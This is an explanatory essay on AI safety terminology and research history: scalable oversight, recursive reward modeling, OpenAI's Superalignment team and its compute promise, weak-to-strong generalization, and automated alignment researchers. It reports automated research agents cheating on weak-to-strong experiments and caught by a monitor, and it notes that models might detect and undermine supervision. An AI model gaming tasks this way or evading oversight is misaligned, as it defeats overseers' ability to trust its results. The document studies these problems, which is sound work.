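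Unlike a name, the book's title makes a claim that could be false. Critics can answer it by arguing that not everyone would die, whereas critics of "notkilleveryoneism" tend to end up arguing about the word. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, called the book the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI doom and wrote that anyone who read the title would expect a great deal of evidence. Goertzel, whom Yudkowsky tried to persuade to stop building AGI in 2000, disputed the words "everyone dies" directly in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*.

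The objection about accuracy applies even more strongly to the book's title. Byrnes could defend the coinage as the name of a problem, not a prediction. The title predicts that everyone dies, so a reader who expects some people to survive a takeover has to reject it as worded. *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a parody on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats Nostalgebraist's point about mortality as a joke. It announces a rival book and professes surprise that people seriously debated whether death exists.

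The book's title did not solve the naming problem because it can't serve as the name of a job or research field. A reader who is convinced by the book and wants to work on the problem still has to search for "AI safety" or "AI alignment" and sort through everything else those names now cover. The ordinary word "extinction" is often enough to name the danger itself, as in the 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

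## Scalable alignment

Scalable alignment means alignment methods that keep working as an AI becomes more capable than the people supervising it. The term describes only the method, unlike "notkilleveryoneism", which names the disaster to be avoided.

Common alignment methods, including the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, depend on people judging what a model produces. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone who can't follow a long computer program may prefer whichever version looks right, and the model can then learn to write programs that only look right.

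Christiano wanted research to anticipate this problem. In Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, written when he still called the subject "AI control", he defined scalable approaches as those that keep working, and preferably improve, as AI becomes more capable. He wanted to avoid techniques that would eventually break down or need continuous innovation to keep up. He thought researchers could test scalable approaches on existing systems, even though AI was not yet much better at pursuing simple substitute goals than at pursuing what people want.

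### Recursive reward modeling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues asked how to create agents that behave as their user intends. Krueger was then an intern at DeepMind, and two years later he and Critch made their case for "existential safety". The group wanted a solution that was scalable, economical and pragmatic. "Scalable" meant that it could extend to agents with "superhuman performance in a wide variety of general domains". "Economical" was a separate requirement that an aligned agent cost no more and perform no worse than an unaligned one, so that nobody would have a reason to build the unaligned one.

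The approach starts from *reward modeling*, in which a separate program, the reward model, learns what a user wants from their feedback on an agent's behavior. The agent then learns by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model. This lets people train an agent to do things they can't do themselves, as long as judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, it can take a very long time to find a round trip that visits every city on a map exactly once, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route.

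Sometimes people can't judge the result either. Leike and colleagues mention machine code, folded proteins, and a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem appear only later. For such cases they proposed *recursive reward modeling*, in which agents that have learned easier tasks help the user judge harder ones. One of their examples is an agent that writes a fantasy novel:

1. The user chooses simpler tasks that would help in judging a novel, such as summarizing the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop.
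2. The user trains an assistant, A₁, to do these tasks with ordinary reward modeling.
3. The novelist, A₂, writes a draft. A₁ reports on it, and the user scores the draft with the help of the report.
4. A reward model learns from the user's scores, and A₂ learns to write novels that earn higher ones.
5. A₂ can then help the user judge an agent with a still harder task, and so on. In general, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user judge agent Aₖ.

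A patient reader could judge a novel without help, so in this example the assistant mostly saves time. To help judge a folded protein, it would have to make up for the user's lack of knowledge.

Leike and colleagues use an analogy from logic to explain why repeating the procedure might solve harder problems. Let φ(x) mean that the user approves of the behavior x. Ordinary reward modeling is like solving ∃x φ(x), or "there is an x that the user approves of". Adding an assistant is like solving ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), or "there is an x that the user approves of for every y". Suppose A₂ designs a bridge, x, that has to stand up under every load, y. The user can't check every load, but if A₁ has learned to find the one most likely to break the bridge, the user only has to check that one. If A₁ misses a dangerous load, though, the user will approve a bad bridge and A₂ will learn to design more like it.

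Leike and colleagues left open whether such mistakes would accumulate. If each round lost 2% of the accuracy of the one before, only about two-thirds would remain after 20 rounds. They hoped to prevent this, for example by training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. If researchers could limit the errors, they could argue that the whole chain was aligned by showing that the first agent is aligned and that each aligned agent leads to another. This argument would resemble a mathematical proof by induction.

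The proposal covers one agent serving one user and leaves aside whose preferences an agent should follow. The objection about murderous operators therefore applies to it as much as to intent alignment.

### Why the word suited machine learning papers

"Scalable" implies that a method must still work on superhuman AI, without mentioning what such an AI might do to people. People who fear extinction and people who find that fear silly can both agree that a training method shouldn't fail when the model improves. Computer scientists also routinely use the word to praise algorithms and databases.

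Leike and colleagues begin their paper with Atari games and go on to ordering food and answering email. They also mention AlphaGo, a Go program that had already played a brilliant move no human would have recommended. Readers could wonder how a person could have judged that move in advance, even without a theory of superintelligence.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues had explicitly defended this way of writing, arguing that researchers could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents, which could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". It is therefore plausible that "scalable" also made the work more acceptable to skeptical readers, but the word accurately describes the technical requirement, so the people who used it weren't necessarily hiding anything.

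By 2022, DeepMind had a Scalable Alignment Team, which worked on getting very capable AI agents to follow people's wishes, including when people can't easily tell what those wishes are. A neighboring Alignment Team came up with approaches, and the Scalable Alignment Team developed the most promising ones for the strongest models available. Its main idea was to have AI systems criticize themselves, for example through *debate*, in which two agents argue over an answer and a human judges.

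The Alignment Team had to explain how each new project would reduce existential risk, but an outsider could not have guessed this from the team's name. The Scalable Alignment Team studied both long-term risks and harms that language models already caused, so even at DeepMind "scalable alignment" did not refer only to catastrophic-risk work.

### How "scalable oversight" changed its meaning

The related phrase "scalable oversight" refers to the supervision that such methods need. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of handling "aspects of the objective that are too expensive to be frequently evaluated during training". In their example of an office-cleaning robot, the best measure of its work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. The user doesn't have time to do that after every training attempt, so the robot has to learn mostly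 from signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible.

One of their proposals was to show an agent its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts. The agent would still have to learn to do well on all of them, perhaps by discovering which easily observed signals predict the user's real opinion. They suggested a simple test: showing the agent its reward on a random 10% of attempts and checking whether it learns nearly as quickly as it would if it saw every reward.

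Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". With unlimited time, the user in the 2016 example could inspect the office after every attempt, but extra time may not help someone who doesn't know enough to recognize a mistake.

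Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who cowrote the 2016 paper, took part in this change. They were also coauthors of the paper by Bowman and colleagues, which cited the 2016 paper for the idea. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* had already stated in 2021 that, for AGI, scalable oversight was a matter of safety rather than data efficiency or human effort. While "alignment" was spreading to ordinary product work, "scalable oversight" was moving in the opposite direction, from working with a limited budget for feedback to supervising superhuman AI.

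Bowman and colleagues also wanted a way to study the problem before superhuman AI existed. They adopted a proposal called *sandwiching*, in which researchers choose a task where a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts then check how well they did.

Their first experiment used existing answer keys instead of experts. Participants answered either 100 specialized exam questions or 100 questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes for each story question. When they could chat with an unreliable model, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. The researchers excluded one person from each group of five for doing very well without help, which left only eight people in the results.

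The story questions fit the 2016 definition better than the new one. People would normally need 15 to 30 minutes to read each story, so the participants were limited more by time than by ability.

Later writers often attribute the new meaning to the 2016 paper. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites it for the question of how to supervise AI that may be more capable than its evaluator. *The Oversight Game* (2025) does the same, then immediately discusses when oversight is worthwhile, which is closer to the original question.

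Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, give both definitions and argue that there could be too much AI output for humans to supervise long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They propose that the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors without AI assistance, and stop work on it if they can't. They also say there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production. If they are right, the older problem of volume is currently more urgent than the problem of difficulty.

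### Cheap, automated or large

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use "scalable" as Leike and colleagues intended. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes scalable oversight as a way for a weaker system to reliably supervise a stronger one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) applies the term to tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines a chain of AI systems in which each oversees a stronger one, and calculates how many steps work best in simplified games.

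But "scalable" can also just mean cheap. *MM-RLHF* (2025), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, cites "cost-effectiveness and scalability" as reasons developers use other models to label their training data. The researchers used human annotators instead, because even the best models were significantly worse than human experts at comparing responses.

For some researchers, scalability is a matter of computation. In *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (2025), the number of recorded preferences that an algorithm has to process limits scalability. *HelpSteer3* (2025) cites NeMo-Aligner, software that its developers call a "scalable toolkit for efficient model alignment". An engineer could use it to train a large chatbot without expecting that people will ever be unable to supervise a model.

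*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes scalable oversight research as an effort to have AI agents monitor other AI agents, and objects that the monitors face the same risks as the agents they watch. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* uses the term to cover oversight of both agents that act too fast for a person to review and agents that work outside the reviewer's expertise. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) instead uses it for a society in which people in many different roles can recognize when an AI system needs attention.

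One experiment can fit more than one sense of "scalable alignment." *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a 125-million-parameter model to label training data for a 1.3-billion-parameter model. To someone worried about superintelligence, this resembles people supervising an AI more capable than themselves, which researchers study as *weak-to-strong generalization*. But the paper recommends the method because labeling data with a small model is much cheaper than paying people to do it.

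### Amplified oversight and the problem of proof

In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) used "amplified oversight" instead of the usual term, "scalable oversight", because the usual term might suggest monitoring large numbers of situations, which they did not necessarily mean. They meant supervision as good as that of a human who completely understood why an AI had produced a particular output.

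The older term "scalable oversight" persisted even among their colleagues. Their own post lists it as the name of one of the group's subteams, and Bridgers (2024) had given a talk titled *Scalable Oversight* that July. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues use "amplified oversight" but give the older name in parentheses.

A more serious difficulty is that calling a method "scalable" predicts that it will work on systems that people may be unable to evaluate. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) asks what a supervisor should do if an AI trained with such a method seems to be misbehaving. The AI may understand something the supervisor doesn't, or the method may have failed.

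Sandwiching can provide some evidence because experts can check the results, but it can't test a method on AI that no expert understands. Debate has already had problems with models that people can still evaluate. In experiments that Shah and colleagues describe, weaker models that read a debate judged no more accurately than those that didn't, on tasks where the debaters had no extra information. The researchers suspected that the weaker models were poor judges, since the debaters' arguments seemed good, so they were training better judges.

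*Safetywashing* (2024) includes another objection in a list of arguments it calls "dubious". The objection is that scalable oversight, if it means getting superhuman AI to do what people want, is "overly broad" and could include much of the work of making that AI more capable. Leike and colleagues wanted aligned agents to perform as well as any others, so they would expect some overlap. But the overlap makes it easy to describe ordinary product improvements as scalable alignment.

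OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes a model trained to summarize sections of a book and then summarize the summaries. OpenAI was testing "scalable alignment techniques" for tasks that are "difficult or time-consuming" for people to evaluate, but a publisher could want the same model just to get through a pile of manuscripts.

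## Superalignment and safe superintelligence

Superalignment is OpenAI's 2023 name for aligning AI systems much smarter than humans. On 5 July that year, the company announced a Superalignment team led by its co-founder and chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, who had worked on recursive reward modeling at DeepMind. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI asked how people can ensure that such systems "follow human intent".

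OpenAI used "superalignment" only in the title and as the team's name. Elsewhere it called the problem "superintelligence alignment". The shorter term soon became a name for the problem too, and by December the team's own researchers were using it that way.

The question is close to that of intent alignment, but restricted to very capable systems. Both leave open whose intent the system should follow, so a superaligned AI could still serve a murderous operator. OpenAI assigned misuse, bias, disinformation and the safety of current models like ChatGPT to other work. The prefix was useful because "alignment" at OpenAI had, since InstructGPT, included making a product follow instructions, while "superalignment" referred to the part that had not been solved for any product.

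OpenAI wrote in its announcement that superintelligence could lead to human disempowerment or extinction and might arrive within the decade. Shapira reported in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, an opinion piece from the same month, that one member of the Superalignment team called it the "notkilleveryoneism" team. The name "Superalignment" conveyed some of the same idea but was suitable for a job advertisement, which OpenAI included at the end of the announcement.

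OpenAI also explained in a footnote that it had chosen superintelligence as the target, rather than AGI, to stress a much higher level of capability. It didn't know how fast the technology would develop and preferred to aim for the harder problem. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that AGI is mainly about breadth, meaning that a system does well at a wide range of tasks. Such a system could still be not much smarter than the people checking its work.

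### The plan and the promised compute

The team's goal was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years, by July 2027. OpenAI would count the problem as solved only if the evidence also convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety.

The team did not plan to align a superintelligence directly. It wanted to build an *automated alignment researcher*, an AI about as good at alignment research as a human, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power, or compute. The first such researcher would itself have to be aligned, which OpenAI divided into three jobs:

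1. Develop a training method that works on tasks people find hard to judge, partly by having AI systems help evaluate other AI systems (scalable oversight).
2. Check the trained model by automatically searching for bad behavior and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the checks catch them.

Leike thought that people alive today might never work out how to align a system vastly smarter than themselves. He thought the next generation of models would be substantially easier to align and could help align the generation after that. Much of AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview recorded soon after the announcement, is about what an automated alignment researcher would be and whether four years was enough.

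Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the commitment but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan and didn't see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier. The plan needs an AI weak enough for people to align but capable enough to do alignment research they couldn't. People also have to recognize good alignment research when the AI produces it. The plan is promising if judging this research is much easier than doing it. Otherwise, a subtly wrong idea could pass inspection and shape the next, more powerful model.

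OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" fixed the amount in July 2023, though many people remembered the promise as a fifth of the company's computing power. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and later had 1,000, the promise would still be 20 units in total, or 2% of what it later had. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem rather than to a specific team, and it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have argued that other teams' work counted.

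### Weak-to-strong generalization

The team's best-known experiment studied the supervision of superhuman AI by using existing models as stand-ins. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small AI model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superhuman AI. If a weak model can bring out the abilities of a strong one, perhaps people can do the same with an AI smarter than they are.

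The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers trained a small model on a task using correct answers. This weak supervisor then labeled a new set of examples, making some mistakes.
2. They trained a much stronger model, the student, on those flawed labels.
3. They trained the strong model separately on correct answers to see how well it could do. They called this result the strong ceiling.

The student might simply learn to copy its supervisor, mistakes included. The researchers hoped it wouldn't, because a strong model has already learned a lot from its training text. A model that can write complicated code can probably also judge, to some extent, whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to show which task people want done.

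To measure success, they used the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student gets 75% and the strong ceiling is 90%. The PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 15/30 = 0.5, so the student has recovered half the gap. If it had copied its supervisor exactly, it would have scored 60% and its PGR would be 0. PGR doesn't measure how large the gap was or how many mistakes remain. Scores of 60%, 61% and 62% would also give a PGR of 0.5, and the student that scored 75% still gets a quarter of the answers wrong.

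Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | What the model had to do | Gap recovered by simple training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Answer two-choice questions about ethics, common sense and other subjects | About half, when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised it to nearly 80% |
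| Chess puzzles | Find the best first move | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size | Moving up through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modeling for ChatGPT | Predict which response people would prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the human preferences, added roughly 10–20 points |

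Students almost always did better than their supervisors, which was not guaranteed. Larger students also copied their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did, although all were trained to imitate the labels.

The worst results were on reward modeling, the task closest to how OpenAI trained ChatGPT. Burns and colleagues concluded that the usual training with human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. None of their improvements worked on every task, and they did not recommend using any of them in a product.

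The method that most improved results on the language tasks strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they conflict with the supervisor's labels. This helps when the student is right but is risky when it is wrong. The researchers had correct answers to check against, but people supervising a superhuman AI might be unable to tell a justified disagreement from a confident mistake.

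Burns and colleagues pointed out two other ways their setup might be too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. GPT-4 had also read plenty of human text about tasks like those in the tests, whereas nobody has written examples of superhuman performance for a future model to read. One check they suggested was to have third graders supervise the strongest available models and see whether the results looked similar.

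*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical limits on the student's errors and finds that the weak supervisor is one of the main constraints. The supervisor has to do well on new examples, and its confidence has to match how often it is right. People acting as weak supervisors would need both qualities on the questions they find too difficult.

The experiment also measures whether the student gives correct answers, not whether it is trying to do what anyone wants. OpenAI had warned in its announcement that future models might detect supervision and undermine it. The student in the experiment has no reason to mislead its supervisor, so the results can't show how to handle a model that does.

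### The end of the team

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024. Leike posted "I resigned" on 15 May and gave his reasons two days later. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes his statement that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities and that they had "finally reached a breaking point". He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models.

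*Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a forum post that collected the news, initially predicted that another co-founder, John Schulman, would take over Superalignment. OpenAI instead told the roughly 25 people still on the ten-month-old team that it was disbanding the group and moving them elsewhere in the company.

Leike had also complained that the team was "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled to get compute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never got close to the promised 20%. Its compute came through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely turned down its requests for more processors. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the last year.

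The ambiguity matters when judging whether OpenAI broke its promise. In May 2024, more than three of the four years remained, so if the company planned to provide most of the compute near the end, it had not yet missed a deadline. But it had disbanded the team that was supposed to use the compute, and the rejected requests make it hard to believe that OpenAI planned to provide much more later.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. Five said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. But one said the shortage went back to the team's beginning. A later New Yorker investigation supports the main claim. According to Tech Brew, it found that the team received only around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware.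 The two investigations may have shared some sources, but nobody quoted in either claims that the team got its 20%.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said they wanted rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division so that they would not be cloistered. The move had some merit, since people who work beside those building a model have more chances to change it. But it left OpenAI with no team whose whole job was aligning superintelligence, and the researchers kept leaving. By late August, Fortune (2024) listed Schulman, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu among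 the departures. The last three had worked on the weak-to-strong paper.

The announcement could at least be checked, unlike a general statement that OpenAI cared about alignment. It named two leaders, a deadline and a percentage of compute, so reporters could ask whether the team had received it.

### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Gross, a former head of AI at Apple, and the AI researcher Daniel Levy. The company uses "safe superintelligence" as the name of its goal, its intended product and itself. The term refers to a finished system that does not exist yet, whereas "superalignment" refers to a problem that a team might fail to solve.

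"Safe" could describe, for example, a superintelligence that never insults anyone or one that never escapes human control. Sutskever told Bloomberg at the launch that he meant safety as in nuclear safety, not the "trust and safety" work that internet companies do on harmful content. The nuclear sense is much closer to the catastrophic-risk meaning, but it leaves open who should control the system and what evidence would show that it was safe enough to switch on.

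Investors valued SSI at $5 billion in a September 2024 funding round without those details. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a report that SSI was raising more than $1 billion at a valuation of over $30 billion, though it had no revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* later gave the valuation as $32 billion. In mid-2025, Gross left for Meta, which was building its own superintelligence group.

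In July 2026, SSI still had no chatbot and did not sell access to a model, according to the business website i-SCOOP. SSI had just announced a long-term agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia for computing power. On its website, which reads more like a research declaration than a company page, SSI calls building safe superintelligence the most important technical problem of our time.

SSI's name has kept its meaning because the company has had no product to sell. "Alignment" widened at OpenAI because alignment researchers improved something the company was selling. SSI's name has faced very little pressure of that kind. If SSI releases an assistant, it will have to decide whether to call it safe superintelligence, a step toward it, or something else. Until then, outsiders have no product against which to test the word "safe", and SSI's declaration gives them less to check than OpenAI's deadline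 and percentage did.

### What happened to the words

People kept using the word "superalignment" after the team ended. The headline of the news article about Evan Hubinger's September 2026 remark used it for much the same problem OpenAI had described.

In 2025 Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and colleagues proposed "super co-alignment", in which humans and AI would shape their values together so that both could live in a lasting, symbiotic society. They objected that the usual approach only imposes human values on AI. OpenAI had treated human intent as the standard that AI had to meet, but in Zeng's version AI can influence that standard. Someone who worries, as Christiano did, that AI might lead people to accept values they would once have rejected could regard this influence as the danger to avoid.

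The terms from the team's experiment moved further from their original use. Burns and colleagues had noted that their setup had a commercial benefit, since aligning GPT-4 with only weak supervision would be convenient immediately. Other researchers pursued this benefit for its own sake, including those mentioned earlier who used a small model because its labels were cheap.

*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes weak-to-strong generalization backwards, saying that "a weaker learner" improves with imperfect supervision "from a stronger source", as in ordinary teaching. Which model is stronger makes little difference to the paper's purpose of training models when good data are scarce, but it is central to superalignment, where the human supervisors are supposed to be weaker than the models they supervise.

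### Automated alignment researchers after OpenAI's team

Researchers elsewhere continued the plan to automate alignment research, mostly without calling it "superalignment". Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, and Kirchner later published research there. By March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had described an "automated alignment agent" that reduced flattery, political bias and some kinds of harmful compliance in language models with very little human help.

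The following month, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) returned to the weak-to-strong problem. Two human researchers had spent seven days improving four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Anthropic then gave the problem to nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments and share their findings. The copies reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work. The experiment cost about $18,000.

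This success carried over unevenly to new settings. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which they had not worked on. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems it uses to train its own products, it found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries, but a superhuman researcher might be harder to catch.

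Anthropic classified all this, including the experiment Burns and colleagues devised, as "scalable oversight", which it described as the research area of aligning models smarter than humans. Three years earlier, in 2023, this older term had a narrower meaning. OpenAI treated scalable oversight as one part of superalignment, and Burns and colleagues contrasted it with their own approach. They said scalable oversight tries to improve human supervision, while they studied how a model might go beyond the supervision it gets.

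A larger study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, followed in August 2026. It cites Leike and Sutskever's 2023 announcement for the idea that AI companies may eventually let AI agents automate alignment research. The study covered ten failures, including flattery, deception, made-up claims, privacy violations and seeking power. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and learned from one another's results for up to 48 hours. Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result.

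The best methods beat the untrained model on a hidden test for all ten failures, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people with safety research experience, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals.

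The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents, unlike the people, could revise their methods after seeing the scores. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck contributed to it. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, but not in any of the methods the study reports as its results.

The fixes for all ten failures lowered scores on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and the headline figures don't reflect these drops. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could only detect large losses. OpenAI had once described InstructGPT's learning to follow instructions as alignment, and by that standard some of these methods may have made the models slightly less aligned.

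Most of the study also reverses the situation that worried the Superalignment team, because a powerful model was fixing much weaker ones. In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, it found roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's score on an automated behavior test to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that same test. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, a much smaller gap than the Superalignment team had in mind when it wrote about AI "much smarter than humans".

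Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests can measure. They contrasted these with problems where flawed human judgment could let a researcher's errors pass unnoticed, the problems that had made OpenAI want a Superalignment team. Researchers now use the method from 2023 on some of the failures that companies want to remove from today's products. It might eventually help with the harder problems, but improvement on these ten failures is not yet evidence that it will.

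### The widening of "superintelligence"

The meanings of "superalignment" and "safe superintelligence" depend on the meaning of "superintelligence", which has been changing too. In 2023, OpenAI wrote of systems "much smarter than humans". Fortune's reports on the end of the Superalignment team described superintelligence as smarter than all humans combined, a much stricter standard. By April 2026, according to a news story reposted on europe.pub, OpenAI was referring to AI "outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". An AI could meet that description and still be less capable than a large organization of people with good tools.

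These definitions at least all concern a system that outperforms people. In July 2025, however, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. He described something that knows its user well and helps them pursue their goals, perhaps through a pair of glasses. He said superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, but the phrase suggests a product that each customer owns, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence was a system that might take control from everybody.

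In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, introduced the term "humanist superintelligence" for very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He wanted systems with limits, often built for one field such as medicine, rather than unbounded, highly autonomous ones. The word "humanist" is a promise, as "safe" is in SSI's name. Suleyman also changes the meaning of "superintelligence", because a system that is superhuman only at diagnosing illness does not far exceed people at almost all cognitive tasks. Such a system might be much safer for that reason, and worth building. But if it counts as superintelligence, a company can truthfully say it has made superintelligence safe without having solved the problem that worried Bostrom.

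The US government has also adopted the word. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company can set up all three for the models it already sells, even if it never builds a system that is superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

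When people use "superintelligence" more broadly, "superalignment" becomes broader too, even if nobody redefines it. If an assistant in a pair of glasses counts as a superintelligence, an engineer who gets it to follow its owner's instructions can call the work superalignment. OpenAI added the prefix in 2023 to separate this kind of product work from the problem of controlling something much smarter than its makers.

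## What team and institute names say about safety work

People outside an AI company can't watch its researchers work, so they often judge its priorities by the names of its teams. These names are some evidence. When OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, for example, applicants and reporters could tell that some of its researchers were supposed to be working on superintelligence. But each company divides the work differently, and even within one company "safety" can cover both preventing human extinction and keeping a chatbot polite.

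### Teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The table gives the companies' own descriptions of some of their teams. OpenAI's come from undated job advertisements, so they can't show when a team took on a task or whether it still exists.

| Company | Team | Stated work | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Alignment | Getting AI to follow human intent and stay controllable as it becomes more capable | Undated |
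| OpenAI | Preparedness | Measuring dangerous capabilities and making sure safeguards keep up with them | Undated |
| OpenAI | Misalignment research | Finding out how a future AGI could go wrong, well before it can do harm | Undated |
| OpenAI | Agent Safety | Teaching AI agents to make better decisions when a lot is at stake | Undated |
| OpenAI | Trustworthy AI | Studying effects on society, such as what happens when people treat AI as human | Undated |
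| Anthropic | Alignment | Understanding the risks of AI models and keeping future ones helpful, honest and harmless | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Frontier Red Team | Testing what new models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Safeguards | Detecting and blocking misuse of Claude | August 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety and Alignment | Technical work on existential risk | August 2024 |
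| Google DeepMind | Gemini Safety | Safety training for the current Gemini models | August 2024 |

Someone who wants to prevent extinction might apply to OpenAI's Alignment team because of its name. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment* describes the team as focusing on "risks that we can quantify", which could exclude a catastrophe that nobody has been able to measure. OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment* says the same team works to make sure that AI systems "avoid catastrophic behavior". The descriptions may differ because the advertisements date from different years or were aimed at different applicants.

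OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* states the catastrophic-risk meaning most clearly, where the company says it aims to "concretely reduce existential AI risk". The researchers would build realistic demonstrations of AI pursuing goals at odds with human well-being and turn them into repeatable tests for deception and power-seeking. They would also attack whole products until something breaks and study why safety measures fail. The team is part of the Safety Systems division.

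The team described in OpenAI's *Researcher, Trustworthy AI* is also in the division, and works on ways for the public to influence a model's values. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes another group there, which looks for unsafe behavior and goals in the earliest stage of a model's training. OpenAI therefore uses "safety" about as broadly as Krueger says it is used everywhere else.

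Anthropic's Safeguards team does much of what internet companies call trust and safety, though it also tries to stop Claude from helping anyone make a biological weapon. At Google DeepMind, the team that works on existential risk has "AGI" in its name, which distinguishes it from the team that works on the current product. The prefix in "Superalignment" made the same distinction at OpenAI.

### AGI Readiness

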